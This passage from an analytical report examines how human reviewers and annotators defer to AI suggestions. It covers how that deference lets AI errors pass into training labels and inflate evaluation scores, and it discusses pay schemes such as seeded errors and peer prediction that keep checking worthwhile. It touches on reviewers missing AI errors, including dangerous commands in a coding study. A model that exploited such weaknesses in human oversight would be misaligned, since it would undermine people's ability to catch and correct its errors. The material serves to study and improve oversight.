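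In the theory, each output arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average than right ones, but the two groups overlap because some errors look fine and some right answers look odd. The reviewer objects whenever her suspicion passes a cutoff. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups' averages and measures how well she can tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the position of her cutoff relative to the midpoint between the averages. A higher c means she needs to be more suspicious before she objects.

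Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas, where H is the share of wrong outputs caught and F is the share of right outputs falsely flagged:

**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

**c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]**

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28. Spreadsheets provide this function as NORM.S.INV.

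| | Before the targets | After the targets |
|---|---|---|
| H | 40 of 50 (80%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| F | 95 of 950 (10%) | 16 of 950 (1.7%) |
| z(H) | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| z(F) | −1.28 | −2.12 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Criterion, c | 0.22 | 1.06 |

The team can recognise errors just as well as before, but it catches fewer because it now needs more evidence before it objects. Training these reviewers to spot errors would not address the change.

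The criterion can also be converted into the threshold from the earlier calculation, which is how likely an error must seem before the reviewer objects. At the cutoff, the odds that an output is wrong are the overall odds (here 50 to 950) times e^(d′ × c). The threshold is therefore about 8% before the targets and 33% after.

A manager can compare those figures with the harm that each kind of mistake does. If objecting does no harm in itself, a threshold of 33% is right when a miss does about twice as much harm as a false flag, and 8% is right when a miss does about 12 times as much.

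These measures can detect a change even when an audit finds only a few misses. Suppose an audit after the targets took effect puts the total number of misses between 10 and 50. Then d′ could be from about 1.7 to 2.7, so the organisation would learn little about skill, but c would be between about 0.8 and 1.3. If an audit of the same size before the targets had found two misses, c would have been about 0.5 or lower. The two ranges for c do not overlap, because the dashboard already gives a fairly precise count of false flags.

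These measures are harder to interpret if some reviewers stop looking. Suppose the original team accepts half of its outputs without examining them and reviews the rest as before. It then catches 40% of errors and falsely flags 5% of correct outputs, so d′ falls to 1.39 and c rises to 0.95, even though nobody's cutoff has moved on the outputs they examined. A rise in c together with a fall in d′ may therefore mean that reviewers are not opening files. The time they spend on each item could help confirm this.

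A low d′ is not always the reviewer's fault. Gaube and colleagues point out that reviewers need cues that are accessible and arrive in time. Effort won't help a reviewer whose screen leaves out the document she needs. Sensitivity can also fall because the model has improved, if the remaining errors are subtle.

Nor does a change in c prove that a target caused it. Benk and Miller asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who saw its recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present, although their sensitivity and overall accuracy did not differ significantly from those of people working alone. These participants had no target to meet. Those who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different, so expertise may not protect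 reviewers from such shifts. (The participants were members of the public, which makes this weak evidence about professionals.)

The meaning of a high c depends on which decision a study counts as a "yes", so managers should check this before comparing their figures with published ones. Here a high c means reluctance to object to the model. In Benk and Miller's task it means reluctance to say that the theme is present, and in *Beyond AI advice* it means a tendency to reject the AI's advice, the opposite of its meaning here.

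## Whether training labels inherit the reviewers' deference

When a reviewer misses an error on an insurance claim, one customer gets the wrong amount. If the insurer then trains a new model on its reviewers' decisions, that amount is treated as a correct answer, and the new model may make the same mistake on many later claims. Experiments provide good evidence that people produce different labels when they see a model's suggestions. The conclusion that a model trained on those labels makes more mistakes rests more on arithmetic than on experiments.

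### How a decision becomes a label

Reviewers' deference can enter training labels most directly through pre-labels, the model-generated labels that go into the dataset once an annotator has confirmed or corrected them. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation from 2020 to 2025. They describe a shift towards having people verify a model's labels instead of producing their own, and argue that this anchors annotators on the model's answer.

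Organisations can also reuse approvals from ordinary work as training labels, but a reviewer may approve an output without thinking it is correct. A claims reviewer who approves $1,200 may believe that the right figure is $1,260 and that the difference is not worth a dispute. The log records $1,200 as correct. In Anthropic's coding study, testers let through 86.4% of the dangerous commands. A company that trained its next model on those approvals would have taught it that most of these commands were acceptable.

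When a reviewer only monitors a system, she takes no action on most outputs, and a training pipeline may record those outputs as approved. Suppose she opens a fifth of 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong, and catches 80% of the errors among those she opens. She catches about 80 errors, and the other 420 are labeled correct, including about 400 in outputs she never opened.

A target like naviHealth's could make this worse. Suppose a company keeps patients' stays within 1% of its software's projections and later adds those stays to the software's database. The projections would look almost perfect in the new records, even if some patients had left too early.

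In preference rating, a rater compares two or more chatbot answers, usually without a suggested rating to confirm, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce more answers like the ones raters prefer. The ratings can still reflect deference if raters ask an AI which answer is better. They have more reason to do so if their pay or standing depends on agreeing with other raters, who may have asked the same AI.

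### What missed errors do to a model's score

Suppose a model labels 10,000 items and gets 500 wrong, so its true accuracy is 95%. Reviewers correct half of the errors, which leaves 250 wrong labels in the dataset. If the organisation then scores the model against these labels, its answers match on the 9,500 items it got right and on the 250 errors the reviewers missed, for a score of 97.5%.

The table shows how the score changes with the reviewers' catch rate. The last column gives the score of a hypothetical perfect model, which loses a point for each wrong label.

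| Errors caught | Wrong labels left | Model's score | Perfect model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| 50% | 250 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 30% | 350 | 98.5% | 96.5% |

The more errors reviewers miss, the better the model looks. If they catch 50% of its errors, it looks as good as a model that makes no mistakes, and if they catch fewer, it looks better. An organisation choosing between its current model and a better one could therefore reject the better one because its reviewers missed errors.

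In the earlier example, a team's catch rate fell from 80% to 50% after its manager set targets. The model's score would have risen from 96.0% to 97.5% even though the model hadn't changed. If the manager had asked for fewer interventions because she thought the model was improving, the higher score would have seemed to confirm her view.

These figures assume that somebody rules on every intervention and restores the model's answer if it was right. Without that step, false flags also stay in the dataset as wrong labels. The model's score is then 100% minus the intervention rate, so a team that meets a target for fewer interventions also raises the model's score. For the same team, the score would have risen from 86.5% to 95.9%.

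### Why recurring mistakes do more harm than random ones

Random labeling errors in a dataset do limited damage to a model trained on it, because most labels for any given kind of item are still right. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 items are claims in a foreign currency. If 250 wrong labels fall at random, about five of them will be on foreign claims. The new model can still learn how to handle foreign claims from the other 195, which are labeled correctly.

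Reviewers who defer to the model produce a different pattern of errors. Suppose the old model never converts foreign amounts, and reviewers catch this 40% of the time. Then 120 of the 200 labels on foreign claims are wrong, all in the same way. A new model that learns the most common treatment of these claims won't convert the amounts either, so it will get every one wrong. These wrong labels do much more harm than those in the random case, even though there are fewer than half as many.

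Deciding each label by a majority vote of several reviewers makes this worse. If each reviewer catches the currency mistake 40% of the time, the catch rate falls to 35% with three reviewers and 32% with five. Majority voting helps only if each reviewer catches the mistake more than half the time. At 60% each, five reviewers would catch it 68% of the time.

The example is extreme because the old model gets every foreign claim wrong. If it got 60% of them wrong, most of the labels would be wrong only if reviewers caught fewer than one in six of those errors. But catch rates can be low enough to matter. In the emissions experiment, annotators caught 31% of counting-rule errors. At that rate, most labels for a type of table would be wrong if the AI broke the rules on more than about 72% of such tables.

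Deference doesn't necessarily make each new model worse than the last. Suppose that of the 500 errors, 300 are obvious and reviewers catch 80% of them, while 200 are subtle and reviewers catch 5%. They catch 250 in total. If the next model reproduces the labels exactly, it makes 250 errors instead of 500.

But 190 of those 250 errors are subtle. Equally careful reviewers will catch only about 58 of the 250, or 23%, so the new model will score 99.4% although its true accuracy is 97.5%. The errors that remain after each round are the ones reviewers are worst at seeing, so the score becomes less informative even as the model improves.

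### Schroeder and colleagues' experiment

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much a model's suggestions change people's labels. The researchers mainly used 200 excerpts from group discussions in New York about community resources and COVID vaccine decisions. Annotators recruited through Prolific chose which of 20 themes each excerpt contained, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five people labelled each excerpt, and the researchers counted a theme as present if at least three of them chose it.

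Annotators worked in one of four conditions:

- They saw only the excerpt.
- They also saw a list of themes that GPT-4 had chosen, under the words "Suggested tags".
- They saw the same list under the words "Suggested tags from AI".
- They saw GPT-4's themes already highlighted in the form.

The researchers then repeated parts of the experiment with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, and with discussions from Boston. In all, 410 people produced more than 7,000 annotations.

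The table gives the share of GPT-4's suggestions that also appeared in the group's labels for the New York excerpts.

| Annotators who had to agree | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56% to 65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28% to 38% |

The range in the last column covers the different ways of presenting the suggestions, so telling people the tags came from an AI can't have made much difference at the usual three-person threshold. Llama's suggestions had a smaller but still large effect, with 65% overlap.

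The researchers also scored the models against both sets of labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that the model finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's scores were 0.44 and 0.79.

GPT-4's scores tended to rise more for themes on which it and the unaided annotators had disagreed more. The largest rise, from 0.20 to 0.76, was for health education by community organisations. Its score for discussion of the post-pandemic future was already 0.81 and did not change.

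A shift of this size can change a study's conclusions. Unaided annotators found only four excerpts in which people said they based vaccine decisions on data, making this the rarest personal motivation. Annotators who saw the suggestions found 19, making it tied for second most common.

The suggestions did not save time. Annotators working alone averaged 54 seconds per excerpt, while those with GPT-4's suggestions averaged between 66 and 79 seconds, though some of the difference comes from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident and failed simple comprehension checks no more often than those working alone, so there is no sign that they had stopped reading. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that annotators who were paid differently might approve suggestions faster.

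This is strong evidence that suggestions move labels towards the model, but it does not establish that the labels got worse. The themes are a matter of interpretation, and the unaided annotators often disagreed with each other. With 20 themes to consider, some annotators will have forgotten one they would have accepted if reminded of it. Annotators who knew the communities might also have resisted the suggestions more. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 are now old models, and a current model's suggestions would probably be more worth accepting.

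Llama's scores suggest that a second AI model is a poor check on the first. Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, well above the 0.44 it scored against labels from people working alone. The two models apparently interpreted the themes in similar ways that people did not.

Schroeder and colleagues used the labels to score models, not to train them. They accept that scoring a model against labels it has influenced is bad practice, but expect it to happen more as organisations build systems in which people review a model's output.

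### Agreement between annotators who saw the same answer

Organisations often judge labels by how much their annotators agree, but agreement is misleading if the annotators could all have taken the answer from the same AI.

Suppose annotators answer yes-or-no questions and get 80% right on their own. An AI also gets 80% right, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. Then suppose each annotator copies the AI on 80% of the questions and answers the rest on her own.

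| | Everyone works alone | Everyone copies on 80% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| How often two annotators agree | 68% | 88% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy of a majority of five | 94% | 81% |

The copied labels score far higher on Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, assumed here to be 50%. But each annotator is exactly as accurate as before, and the majority vote is much less accurate, because five people who mostly repeat one AI cannot correct its mistakes.

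In the experiment on vaccine discussions, all five annotators agreed with 8% of GPT-4's suggestions when they worked alone and 38% when the form highlighted the suggestions in advance. A researcher who saw only the 38% figure might have thought her instructions were unusually clear.

Copying also defeats methods that score workers without knowing the right answers. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, explain that these methods usually reward workers whose answers correlate with other people's. An AI's answer takes almost no effort to obtain, and two workers' AI answers may correlate more strongly than their considered opinions do, in which case copying earns a higher score than answering independently. Zhang and colleagues propose a score that discounts agreement that the AI's answers alone could explain.

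### How copying can reverse a preference

Zhang and colleagues give the ranking of chatbot answers as a case where the developer wants people's own opinions. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, but a share d of all raters copy an AI that prefers B. Then the share who choose A is

0.7 × (1 − d)

This falls below half when d exceeds 1 − 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 29%. Fewer than a third of the raters can therefore reverse the result, and even fewer are needed when opinion is more closely divided.

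| Raters who really prefer A | Copying needed to make B win |
|---|---|
| 55% | 9% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 70% | 29% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 90% | 44% |

Careless raters do much less damage. If 29% of raters chose at random instead of copying, A would still get 64% of the votes.

Copying weakens the training signal well before it reverses the result. Developers commonly use such comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. In the standard method, the gap between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first. If 70% prefer A, the gap is ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 0.85. If 20% of raters instead copy a model that prefers B, 56% choose A and the gap shrinks to 0.24, so training still favours A, but only slightly.

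The number of raters matters too. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* says that most researchers use between one and five raters per item, often too few to capture how much people disagree. If 70% of people prefer A, the majority of three honest raters would still choose B 22% of the time. If each rater also had a 20% chance of copying the model's choice of B, this would rise to 41%.

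All of this assumes that raters who copy an AI would otherwise have split between A and B like everyone else, and that the AIs they consult all prefer B. If the AIs had different preferences, the effects of copying would partly cancel out.

Paying raters for agreement reduces their incentive to resist copying. While fewer than 29% of raters copy, a rater who prefers A is more likely to match a randomly chosen colleague by choosing A. Above 29%, she is more likely to match by choosing B, and each rater who switches gives the others more reason to switch. This is the same problem as with the supervisor who has seen the AI's answer, but it can arise without anyone in charge.

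It is hard to say how many raters copy. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that as many as 40% of workers on one platform used AI when asked to summarise texts. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using AI for open-ended questions. Both figures are above 29%, but they concern writing, where AI saves much more effort than it does in choosing between two answers.

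### Time limits and quality checks for chatbot raters

Workers' accounts give some idea of the conditions in which they produce these ratings. The tech workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025, and interviewed 15 of them, for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Many rated search results or chatbot answers for contractors such as Telus, GlobalLogic and Outlier.

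About 69% had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A Telus worker said he would be paid for only five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even though the video could last three hours. A former Outlier worker had five minutes to read an essay-length answer, grade it and write feedback. On some Outlier projects, a task that ran past its maximum time expired, and the worker earned nothing for it.

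In the earlier calculation, a limit like this raises t, the cost of checking properly. A rater who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task halves her hourly pay, and a rater whose task expires earns nothing for it. Raters therefore have good reason to rely on a quick impression, or on an AI's opinion if they can get one.

A reviewer who is short of time can also skip or escalate a task. More than 60% of workers whose tasks had estimated times did so at least occasionally because the time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. This prevents some rushed ratings, but it may also leave the hardest items to the people most willing to rush.

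According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google's raters were once encouraged to hand over specialised content they lacked the expertise to judge. In late 2024, Google began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

The survey recruited respondents through a union, social media and workers' networks, which probably attracted people with complaints, so its percentages are a poor guide to raters in general. Other accounts vary. In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes a short spell of AI training work where the software timed every task and gave it to someone else if he ran over. In his previous government job, managers would delay a launch by weeks to fix a bug, and he called timing work that needed accuracy a "crazy reverse incentive." But a rater interviewed by Nieman Lab described Outlier as an "incredibly helpful" source of income. She mostly worked in 30-minute blocks, reviewing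 real conversations against a list of criteria.

There is less evidence about scoring by agreement. The workers whom AWU-CWA and TechEquity interviewed described weekly quality-control tasks and, at GlobalLogic, an expected accuracy of 97%. Both may rely on answers that an expert settled in advance, which would not reward copying colleagues. But a former Outlier worker said his company treated subjective projects as objective, and that people without his expertise had marked down his work. Half of the survey's respondents found the standards for staying in good standing somewhat unclear, and another 36% very unclear. Raters who don't know the standard may feel safest giving the obvious answer.

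Munir and colleagues give a broader reason to suspect that agreement matters. They report that organisations commonly select annotators for past accuracy, speed and low disagreement with others. In several of the studies they reviewed, workers said they could be refused payment and penalised across a whole platform for departing from the instructions. Munir and colleagues conclude that this discourages people from giving their own opinions, especially if their culture differs from that of the people who wrote the instructions.

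### Reasons the next model may not inherit the errors

Much training data comes from people who never see a suggested label. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes how hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI. They read a user's request and summarise what they think the user wants before they rate and criticise a set of answers, and they have no proposed rating to confirm.

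Training labels are only as independent as the people who produce them. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that contractors on OpenAI projects were dismissed for using AI in their work, and that one contractor saw it happen "all the time". The people who check the contractors' work are not allowed to use AI either. They look for signs of AI use such as repetitive wording and very fast completion, so a rater could lose pay for being slow on one project and be suspected of using AI for being fast on another.

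Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers, 38 of them partly to train machine-learning models. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed answers written by AI, and six of those kept such answers in their data without treating them differently. Ratings copied from a model are harder to detect than copied text because they have no writing style to examine.

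A model can learn to program by trial and error, without depending on anyone's opinion, because a computer can run the code and check whether it works. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about people who train AI, points out that few other activities give such clear feedback. No objective test can establish whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good, so AI companies have paid professionals to write ideal answers and detailed lists of what makes them ideal. A person who writes an answer from scratch has no answer from the model to defer to, but somebody still has to judge whether later answers meet the criteria.

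An AI can also do the judging. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested six models on ten datasets and found that an AI could sometimes replace human annotators. Using an AI judge removes reviewers' deference but leaves the judge's own mistakes. Munir and colleagues warn of a loop in which earlier versions of a model validate the data for later ones. Calderon and colleagues' test needs a modest set of human labels for comparison, and the AI would pass too easily if the annotators had seen its answers.

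The best argument against worrying about inherited deference is that assisted labels may still be better than unaided ones. Calderon and colleagues cite studies in which AI models outperformed online workers. If unaided annotators labeled 90% of 10,000 items correctly, they would leave 1,000 wrong labels, four times the 250 left by the reviewers who caught half of the model's 500 errors.

Which set trains the better model depends on where the errors are. If the unaided annotators' 1,000 errors were scattered, about 20 would fall on the 200 foreign claims, and the new model could still learn to convert currencies. The assisted labels have fewer errors, but because those errors are concentrated on the foreign claims, the model could learn not to convert. On all the other items, the assisted labels would have far fewer errors.

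People's own errors can also recur. Most annotators in the emissions experiment misjudged the BlackBerry table. Blind annotators could easily have made the same mistake about how to count emissions from electricity, and a model trained on their labels would have learned it.

A new model may also be less affected by bad labels. If it has already learned about exchange rates, it might treat 120 unconverted claims as mistakes, or it might learn from them that this insurer does not convert, and we cannot predict which from the arithmetic.

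### A retraining test

An organisation can find out whether its own labels pass on errors by training two models and comparing them.

1. Two groups of annotators label the same random sample of items. One group works blind, and the other sees the current model's pre-labels and works under the usual targets.
2. The organisation trains two copies of the same starting model, one on each set of labels, with identical settings. It repeats the training several times, because results vary from one run to the next.
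3. It gives both models a fresh set of items. People who have not seen any model's output establish the right answers from the original documents.

The last step requires checking only the items on which the two models differ, because an item they answer identically cannot affect which model is more accurate. If they differ on 120 of 2,000 items and each check takes ten minutes, the comparison takes 20 hours. If the blind-trained model is right on 75 of those 120 items and the other on 45, chance in the selection of items would rarely produce such a gap.

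The assisted labels could produce a model that is better on most items but worse on a few important ones, and overall accuracy could hide this. The organisation should also count how often each new model repeats the old model's mistakes on the same items. If the model trained on assisted labels repeats many more of them, it probably inherited them through the labels.

Blind labels take longer to produce, so the two sets should also be compared at equal labelling time. If blind labelling takes twice as long, that could mean comparing a model trained on 5,000 blind labels with one trained on 10,000 assisted labels. A developer might reasonably prefer assisted labels if they give better results in that comparison, even if they give worse results when the two sets are the same size.

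Two more sets of labels would help explain a difference. The first would come from annotators who see the pre-labels but have no targets, which would help separate the effect of the targets from automation bias. The second would have as many errors as the assisted labels, but scattered at random. The organisation can make this set if it knows the right answers for the training items. Training on it would test whether errors that follow the model do more harm than the same number of random ones.

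Preference ratings have no right answer to check against, so the comparison needs a large group of new raters who work without AI. If 70% of people prefer answer A, a majority of 25 raters will choose A about 98% of the time. The organisation can then check which of the two models matches that majority more often, especially on pairs where the AI that the original raters might have consulted favours the other answer.

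## Paying annotators so that checking is worth their effort

If a retraining test shows that assisted labels pass on the model's errors, an obvious response is to pay annotators for correct labels. This costs more as the model improves, because checking then seldom earns an annotator anything extra. Bastani and Cachon named this the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025.

According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a company in this position may rationally delay adopting a better model, drop the review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable model because it keeps people engaged. Similarly, in an earlier model from Athey, Bryan and Gans's *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an employer who needs a person's effort tends to invest less in making the AI reliable.

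### Why accuracy pay becomes unaffordable

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, work out how fast the cost rises. In their model, p now stands for the probability that the AI gets an item wrong. An annotator chooses an effort e between 0, where she submits the AI's answer unread, and 1, where she catches every error.

In the simplest case, an annotator who puts in effort e catches a share e of the errors, and the effort costs her the equivalent of e²/2 dollars per item. Full effort (e = 1) therefore costs her 50 cents per item, and an effort of 0.8 costs her 32 cents.

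Suppose the employer wants her to catch 80% of errors and pays her R for every item that ends up right. She collects R when the model was right, and also when it was wrong and she caught the error. After subtracting her effort, she expects

R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2

A little more effort raises the annotator's expected pay at the rate Rp and her costs at the rate e. She therefore increases her effort until e = Rp, so the employer has to offer R = 0.8 ÷ p to get an effort of 0.8.

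| Model's error rate | Reward per correct item | Expected pay for each error she catches |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8 | about $100 |
| 1% | $80 | about $10,000 |
| 0.1% | $800 | about $1 million |

The annotator's effort costs her 32 cents an item in every row. Nearly all the rest of her pay is for the model's work. At an error rate of 0.1%, an annotator who accepts everything unread earns $799.20 an item, and a diligent one earns $799.84. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes the same free-riding in finance, where better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, so the worker can demand more pay.

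Fines would be much cheaper. An employer who charged the annotator $800 for each miss could get the same effort for base pay of about 48 cents an item. But a single miss would cancel her pay for nearly 1,700 items, and few people would take that job. Yin and colleagues rule out fines by assuming that payments cannot be negative.

### Gold questions and agreement checks

The result does not depend on the numbers in this example. Yin and colleagues prove that if each correct item adds a fixed amount to an annotator's pay, and she values every dollar equally, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. More complex rules, such as a bonus for reaching 99% accuracy, may slow the growth but cannot stop it, because the minimum payment still rises with the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p increases a hundredfold, while its logarithm only triples.

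Labelling companies often base pay on gold questions, which are items with known answers mixed into the ordinary work. This doesn't solve the problem if the gold questions are typical items, because the model gets them right as often as any others, and an annotator who copies it passes almost all of them. Scoring only some of the items does not lower the company's bill either. If 5% of items are gold questions and the model errs 0.1% of the time, each correct gold answer has to earn $16,000, which again averages $800 an item.

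Paying for agreement with a colleague has the same weakness. Suppose the colleague catches 80% of errors. When the model is wrong, an annotator who catches the error matches her colleague 80% of the time, and one who misses it matches 20% of the time. Effort therefore raises her chance of a match by 60 percentage points, but only on the few items the model got wrong. The reward for a match has to be 0.8 ÷ (0.6p), where p is the model's error rate, or about $1,333 when p is 0.1%.

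The proof of the general result keeps the payment rule fixed while the model improves, so it doesn't cover an employer who knows the error rate and adjusts the rule to match. At an error rate of 0.1%, a prize of $977 for each batch of 1,000 items without a single error would sustain an effort of 0.8 at an average cost of 80 cents an item. But awarding the prize requires someone to establish the right answer to all 1,000 items, and an employer who can do that has little need for the annotator. If the prize depended on a random sample of 50 items from the batch, the average cost would go back up to about $16 an item.

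### A bonus for catching seeded errors

Yin and colleagues propose paying annotators for catching seeded errors, which they call sentinel tasks. An organisation that already plants errors to measure its reviewers can also use them to set pay. For each item, the employer replaces the model's usual answer with a deliberately wrong one with probability s. The annotator earns a bonus b if she corrects it.

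Copying earns her nothing on a seeded error, and since she does not know which items are seeded, she has to check them all. She chooses her effort so that

**s × u(b) × h′(e) = c′(e)**

u(b) is the value of the bonus to the annotator, h′(e) is how much a little more effort improves her catch rate, and c′(e) is how burdensome that extra effort is to her. The model's error rate does not appear in the formula.

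In the simple case, the condition becomes e = s × b, where e is the annotator's effort, s is the share of items seeded with errors, and b is the bonus for catching one. If 5% of items are seeded and the bonus is $16, her effort is 0.8, meaning she catches 80% of the seeded errors. The employer then expects to pay 0.05 × 0.8 × $16, or 64 cents an item, regardless of the model's error rate.

The cost per item is now fixed, but the cost per real error is not. At an error rate of 10%, the employer spends $8 in bonuses for each real error that the annotator catches. At 0.1% it spends $800, which is far less than $1 million but may still be too much. If a miss does $200 of harm, the employer would do better to accept the failures. (Base pay and the work of preparing the seeded errors come on top.)

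Seeding fake errors also has the same benefit as using a less reliable model, which employers might prefer, according to Bastani and Cachon. The annotator sees errors often enough to stay alert, and the employer can remove any fake ones she misses.

Yin and colleagues report that combining this bonus with a method for choosing which items people should label reduced the money needed to reach a given precision by about 80% on data from a US post-election survey and about 70% on data about proteins. The annotators were simulations that responded to the bonus as the theory predicts, and the budgets for the competing methods were set high enough to produce an effort of 0.8, so the savings illustrate the theory more than they test it. The method still did better when the simulated annotators put in only 25% to 75% of the expected effort, which suggests that it can tolerate small mistakes in the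 formula. Real people may depart from the formula in other ways, as the emissions annotators did when a prize for accuracy had no clear effect on them.

### What happened when people could earn a bonus

The experiment in *When Thinking Pays Off* paid participants but did not use seeded errors. It tested two kinds of bonus for working without the AI. The 180 participants, in three equal groups, had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they could accept the AI's answer with a click or classify the photograph themselves.

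One group earned 6 pence for every right answer, with no bonus. A second earned 3 pence for a right answer and another 3 pence if they had chosen to classify the photograph themselves. The third also earned 3 pence for a right answer, but its bonus was 6 pence and applied only when the AI had low confidence.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every item | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 51% | 13% | 20% |
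| Chose to classify, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

With a bonus on every item, an employer could pay for independent work and receive the model's answer instead. Anyone could choose to classify a photograph, enter the answer the AI had just suggested, and collect the extra money if it was right. Some of the matching answers must have been honest agreement, but several participants wrote that they entered the AI's answer to get the bonus.

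Paying the bonus where the AI was unsure appears to have worked better, but the evidence that it raised accuracy is thin. Accuracy rose by about 0.1 standard deviations overall, and by about 0.25 on the photographs where people usually beat the AI. The study reports both gains as statistically significant, but with 60 people in each group, a simple comparison would normally need a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations to reach significance. The fall in reliance on the AI was far larger and is much more convincing.

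This drop in acceptance was sometimes undesirable. On photographs where the AI was usually better than people, participants with the targeted bonus accepted its answer 52% of the time, compared with 73% without a bonus. They also found the task more mentally demanding.

Targeting works only if the model's stated confidence is a good guide to where it errs. Bastani and Cachon favour a similar arrangement, in which the AI is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look. Targeting does not protect against errors the model makes confidently, whereas an employer can seed errors among the confident answers too.

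### Pass marks and payment by the catch

Employers who use gold questions often pay a fixed bonus to anyone who passes. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse such a scheme for people who compare chatbot answers. They conclude that gold questions should have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary items. In experiments on Prolific, questions chosen this way revealed more about annotators' behaviour than the usual attention checks, which tell people which option to select.

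Questions with near-certain answers are harder to use as tests when annotators have AI assistance. If one chatbot answer is so much better that nobody disputes it, an AI will probably choose it too. Such questions can catch an annotator who clicks at random, but one who asks an AI will probably pass. A question can test whether an annotator resists a wrong suggestion only if she is shown one.

A pass mark may also be an inefficient way to pay. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare it with a bonus that rises steadily with the annotator's measured quality. They calculate how much worse off the employer is under each scheme than if it could observe quality directly. With n checked items, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n under the rising bonus, but more slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n), under a pass mark. Increasing the checks from 100 to 400 would cut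 the loss to a quarter under the rising bonus and to about 44% under the pass mark.

The case for paying annotators for each seeded error they catch, rather than for reaching a pass mark of, say, 80%, assumes that they can adjust their effort by small amounts. If they can only choose between a few levels, such as reading the item or not, earlier theory finds that a pass mark works best.

Neither scheme is much use if a task has no right answer, as when two people prefer different replies from a chatbot. Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether an annotator gives the same answer when she repeats a task. In their model, a careless annotator chooses between two answers at random, so she would match her earlier choice only half the time. But an annotator can pass this check by copying an AI that answers consistently.

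### Paying for agreement without a right answer

Economists have a family of methods for this problem, called peer prediction. A participant earns more if her answer helps predict what the others answered. An honest answer usually helps, because everyone is responding to the same question. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) explains the idea and applies it to evaluating and training AI models.

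Under the right conditions, nobody can gain by lying as long as the others are honest, and no other stable arrangement pays anyone more. The standard proof assumes that everyone has the same expectations about how people will answer. Qiu and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic, and prove that the guarantee holds approximately without it if the group is large and varied.

One version, called correlated agreement, gives an annotator a point when she agrees with a colleague on the same question and deducts a point when her answer matches the colleague's answer to a different question. The deduction is meant to stop people from always giving the most common answer. If 5% of messages are toxic, two annotators who label everything "not toxic" will always agree on the same message, but their answers will also always match across different messages, so they score zero.

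This fails when annotators share an AI, because the AI's answers vary from question to question, just as honest ones do. In the earlier example, honest annotators and the AI were each right 80% of the time. With two equally likely answers, two honest annotators agree on 68% of questions and would agree on 50% by chance, so they score 18 points out of 100. Two who copy the AI agree on every question, so they score 50.

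### Discounting what the AI already said

Conditioned correlated agreement, the mechanism Zhang and colleagues propose, removes that advantage by comparing only questions to which the AI gave the same answer.

1. The organisation has an AI answer the questions, preferably the AI that it thinks annotators may be using.
2. It groups the questions by the AI's answer. All those on which the AI chose A go into one group, and all those on which it chose B go into another.
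3. Within each group, it works out which pairs of answers count as agreement. These are the pairs that two annotators give to the same question more often than chance would predict. With two options, that normally means identical answers.
4. It takes a question that the annotator answered and randomly picks a colleague who answered it too. She gains a point if they agree.
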